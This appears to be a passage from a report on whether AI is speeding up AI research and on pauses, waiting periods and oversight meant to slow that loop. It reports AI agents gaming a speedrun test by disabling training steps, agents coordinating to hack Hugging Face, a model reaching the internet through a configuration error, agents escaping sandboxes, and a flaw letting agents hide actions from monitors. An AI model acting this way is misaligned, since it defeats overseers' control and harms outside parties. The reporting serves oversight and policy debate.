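Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response, although they don't have the data to use it. Estimates based on a 2023 study imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers, though this may not hold for today's agents. If a company spends its money efficiently and AI workers account for 10% of its research spending, 10% more of them should add about 1% to research effort. One ECI point would therefore add 1.5% to 3%. AI workers would have to account for 30% to 60% of research spending for a point to add 9%, and at least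 half for it to add 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low.

The strongest reason to think 9% is too low is that it is an average. Suppose AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would add about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

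METR's November estimate is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the doubling in Anthropic's pace built up evenly since early 2025, each point added 4% or less. If most of it came from the last few points, the company could be close to the threshold. The more cautious estimates, from 2% to 4%, are below even the 7% threshold, so AI probably fell short on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, though it is much less certain that it still does.

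### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Companies have published many figures on how much their researchers use AI, and most of these figures have risen very quickly. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure may be a little too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and other programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

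Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

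The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. If a researcher stops giving Claude close directions and only supervises, a task can move from "collaborates" to "leads" even if it takes just as long. Many tasks may have been just below the line for "leads" in February, and a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings by examining Slack messages and other internal records.

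If Claude had done that 26% of the work without taking up any of the researchers' time, research would have gone at least 1.35 times as fast, as long as compute didn't limit it. Time spent supervising Claude lowers this minimum, and Claude's help with other tasks raises it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. For every day of human work in the research organisation, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days, up from less than one before June.

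An agent can spend hours on an approach that fails, so its running time doesn't measure its output. If an agent got as much done in a day as a person, OpenAI would have about 4.1 times as much research labour as its people alone provide. With labour again counting for a third of research, the pace would rise about 1.6-fold, the same as for the gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

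OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. This is closer to a measure of research progress than lines of code, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown considerably. The company says its overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these figures.

Some of the most useful evidence concerns researchers no longer having to wait for technical help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. People also post less in one of the main channels for technical help. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent straight away can finish an experiment sooner, although nobody has worked out how much time this saves.

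### More code than people can review

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged a day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have written more by hand while Claude did most of the work, so Claude or other programs probably wrote a good part of that 20% too.

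Writing code is also only one part of research. If it took up a third of an engineer's time and now goes eight times as fast, the engineer finishes projects only about 1.4 times as fast, because the rest of the time goes on deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and checking results. Some of this other work grows when there is more code. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Automated review may help. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

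Extra work may also be worth less than the work people chose to do before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't put the company four years ahead. The same is true outside AI companies. Programmers recorded about a billion changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in 2025 and were on course for 14 billion in 2026, but software has surely not been improving 14 times as fast.

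### AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR has tried to measure research output directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of further improvements by people and by AI agents.

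METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that people spent about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500. METR then gave several AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for inference and experiments.

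Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle but thought most of them were routine adjustments. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

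These gains are much smaller than the roughly 52-fold speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview achieved in Anthropic's own test of rewriting a small training program. The tests used different models, but they also started from different code. Anthropic says the speed-up in its test depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that this speed-up doesn't represent a gain in real training. By the time METR's agents began, people had been improving the NanoGPT code for nearly two years and had already found most of the easy gains.

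The 15% test leaves out a part of the feedback loop in which AI makes models cheaper to run, so more of them can work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra loop could be enough to start an acceleration even if the main loop alone was too weak. In METR's study, though, spending more on agents stopped helping after a few thousand dollars. If that is typical, having many more agents of the same quality would add little.

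Results from one heavily optimised program may not apply to others. METR also tested agents working alone, while researchers at AI companies choose the agents' tasks and step in when they go wrong. People and agents working together could do better than either alone, although METR's earlier work found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. METR didn't test the newest models either, such as Claude Opus 5, which is much better than Opus 4.8 at solving unfamiliar puzzles.

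### The trend in AI ability

If AI were making research much faster, models should be improving faster too. The highest ECI score rose 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 12 points a year. The AI Futures Project puts the current rate at 15 points a year, which is faster but not dramatically so.

Anthropic's figures for its own models show a sharper change with Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its size depends on when the change began. Growth almost doubled, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the change began with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4, if it began with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on one model. That model might be unusually good because of a larger training run or a lucky discovery rather than a lasting increase in the pace of research.

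A steady trend is also hard to interpret, because ECI scores combine the effects of software and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, 4.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would together add about 17 points a year. Tenfold growth in efficiency with no growth in compute would add 15. Both totals are close to the observed rate, but the first case implies a threshold of 15% and the second a threshold of 7%.

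Growing compute could also hide a large increase in the speed of software progress. Suppose the pace of software progress doubled, so efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold. With compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, the ECI would rise by about 24 points a year instead of 17, or about 40% faster. It could take several model releases to distinguish this from ordinary variation.

Progress on other measures has sped up more clearly. Anthropic points out that METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. But the faster trend goes back to about 2023, before companies had coding agents, so AI's help with research probably didn't start it.

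### Acceleration that nobody can see yet

A feedback loop could pass the threshold without any obvious change in the trend. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives reviews, experiments and deployment, and σ (not the elasticity of substitution) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain could make research 20% more productive, half of this survives, and further progress becomes 8% harder. R is then 10 divided by 8, or 1.25. Because R is above 1, the effect of the gain grows from one generation of AI to the next. A backlog in code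 review would reduce χ, and if only a third of the benefit survived, R would fall to about 0.8.

This formula doesn't include the speed of research. A company that buys more chips and hires more people may progress much faster while R stays below 1, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. R can also be above 1 while AI is still improving at an ordinary pace.

The generation time limits how quickly the loop's effects can grow. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.1 and a generation takes six months, the extra ability from a small improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double. With one-month generations, doubling takes at least seven months. A loop only slightly above the threshold could therefore go unnoticed for years, then become obvious when generations got shorter.

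Several companies might also pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements, and improvements spreading from the other add 0.4, their combined R is 1.1. A test based on Anthropic's staff and models could miss this. The effect would be weaker if companies kept their best methods secret.

Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any real company, and outsiders lack the data to do so. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It described public knowledge as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much more since then, but neither has said how much of its research budget it spends on running AI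 researchers. Cunningham and colleagues would need that figure for their alternative estimate.

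## Could companies or governments slow it down?

The generation time also depends on human decisions. A company can finish a model and wait before using it for research, and a government can require it to wait. Either step would slow the loop even if AI could do all the research.

### A 30-day review

If ability doubles with every generation and AI has cut a generation to 3 days, ability can double about 120 times a year. If a regulator then requires a 30-day review before a company may use each new model to build the next, ability can double at most about 12 times a year. It would then grow about 4,000-fold in a year, instead of by a factor with 37 digits. Because the review sets a minimum generation time, it also rules out singular growth, in which ability would become infinite in a finite time.

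Twelve doublings a year would still be very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If ability here means algorithmic efficiency, the review would allow progress at about four and a half times today's pace. To hold progress to today's pace, each review would have to last about 4.5 months.

A review also limits the number of generations but not how much capability rises with each one. A company that saved up its improvements and made every model four times as capable as the last would get 24 doublings a year. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can rise within a given period. This would close the loophole, but it would require an agreed measure of capability.

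A rule that covered only new base models would miss a lot, because a company could make large gains between reviews by giving an approved model more post-training, building a better scaffold for it or running many more copies. A better rule would apply to any change that raised the whole system's research ability by more than a set amount. The regulator would have to compare each version with the last approved one, because ten gains of 7%, each too small to trigger a review, would nearly double the system's ability.

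### Amodei's waiting period

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it.

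Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. Amodei calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen. The rule covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so the company can use a new model for safety and security work immediately.

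In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea using the AI Futures Project's takeoff simulation. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". If longer waits caused delays in the same proportion as the 60-day wait, even one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months.

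Using an older model holds research back more when the new one is much better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finishes a model every 60 days and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. If researchers have to wait 60 days to use each new model, they stay one model behind and work at 83% of the speed they could have reached. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would work at half the speed they could have reached.

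Li and colleagues found a much larger effect, with a three-month delay postponing a tenfold pace until roughly year four. Part of the difference may be that they compared their delay with no delay, whereas the AI Futures simulation already includes time for training. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much extra time a given delay would provide.

### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work. OpenAI first paused some of its work after an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to be working separately on security tests, but they coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

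| Company | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some other research, and work on products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
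| Anthropic, November | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

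OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards adds a lasting overhead of roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. Making up for that would take a 1.2-fold gain in efficiency, or about five weeks of software progress at the rate Chan and colleagues use. This delay happens only once, so it sets the loop back without weakening it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its September pause after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed training on 1 October. This pause interfered with the feedback loop most directly, because it stopped the company from using its best models as well as training them. According to OpenAI's account of the security tests, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security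 concerns*, agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, which was meant to give it time to improve its next model's alignment and protect the model's weights (the adjustable numbers a thief would need to copy the model). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

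A six-week delay to a training run sets progress back by less than six weeks if research continues. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, six weeks of research raises it by about 24%. A run that would have taken 90 days could then reach the same result in about 73, recovering 17 of the 42 lost days. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The recovery should be smaller than this estimate because Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

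### Limits on chips and data centres

Governments could also limit compute. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, and a frontier company needs a great many of them, housed in a few large buildings. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else.

A limit on compute would do less to slow research if AI researchers could learn nearly everything from tiny experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 times today's research labour and a regulator halves its compute for experiments. In the CES formula with equal weights, the pace of research falls by about 29% if ρ is 0 and by about 49% if ρ is −0.5, which makes labour a poorer substitute for compute. So a limit would work best if compute was already a serious bottleneck, which is also when a software-driven explosion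 is least likely.

Local opposition to data centres works more slowly. Residents may object to a new site's noise or its use of power and water. If the council refuses permission, the company can look for another site, and chips already installed keep running. Widespread refusals could slow the growth of compute over several years, and with it progress towards full automation, but they would do little to slow a feedback loop that ran on existing chips and took months.

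### The case against slowing down

A company that pauses may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026, partly because of what might happen if one developer paused alone. The pressure to keep going would be far greater during an intelligence explosion. If rivals were advancing at ten times today's pace, a company that stopped for six weeks would miss more than a year of progress at today's pace.

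The same problem exists between countries. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies waited, the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's simulation would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks that an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

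In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making superintelligence very safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead would allow if the country slowed down alone. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

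Lifland is right that a lead of a few months doesn't leave room for a slowdown of many years. But his plan depends on an agreement two rival governments would have to reach and enforce. A waiting period of a few weeks or months is much easier to start with, though it gains much less time. According to Scientific American, in June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could count missiles, but an AI agreement would also have to cover software.

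Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or even decades, so some people would die during a delay who might otherwise have lived. The harm from a short delay is small compared with the benefit of the explosion. If AI compressed ten years of medical progress into one, that progress would still be complete more than eight and a half years early after a four-month delay. The objection is much stronger against a delay of many years, especially if the pause turns out to add little safety.

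A government could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let it hold back every company except a favoured one. The US government has already intervened abruptly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. That order doesn't prove favouritism, but companies would have good reason to want published thresholds that applied equally to everyone.

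For now, companies are mostly limiting themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, supports steps such as outside evaluation but is voluntary. A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become, which would not restrict how quickly AI reached that level. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

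### Checking what happens inside a company

Any of these limits would be hard to enforce, because AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run automated researchers in the afternoon, and the data centre looks the same from outside. A company could therefore keep a model off the market and appear to be waiting while using it to build its successor.

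Anthropic's delay illustrates the difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Some evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's stock market listing documents, which mention a delay of more than a month and in which a false statement would carry legal risk. But the documents don't let outsiders check what the company's researchers are doing in the meantime.

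The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Suppose a new model helps design a better method for detecting when AI systems cheat on training tasks. The method makes future models safer, but probably also better at the tasks.

Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring frontier companies to disclose:

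- how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers
- how much of the research AI does, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how they decide to give a new model wider internal use, and what has gone wrong with internal models

The first item includes the figure that Cunningham and colleagues lacked for their alternative test of whether progress is accelerating. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators could test models before internal deployment or work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear power plants. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

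Evaluators with access to a company's records could check whether it is observing a waiting period much better than outsiders could, but the records may be incomplete. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.
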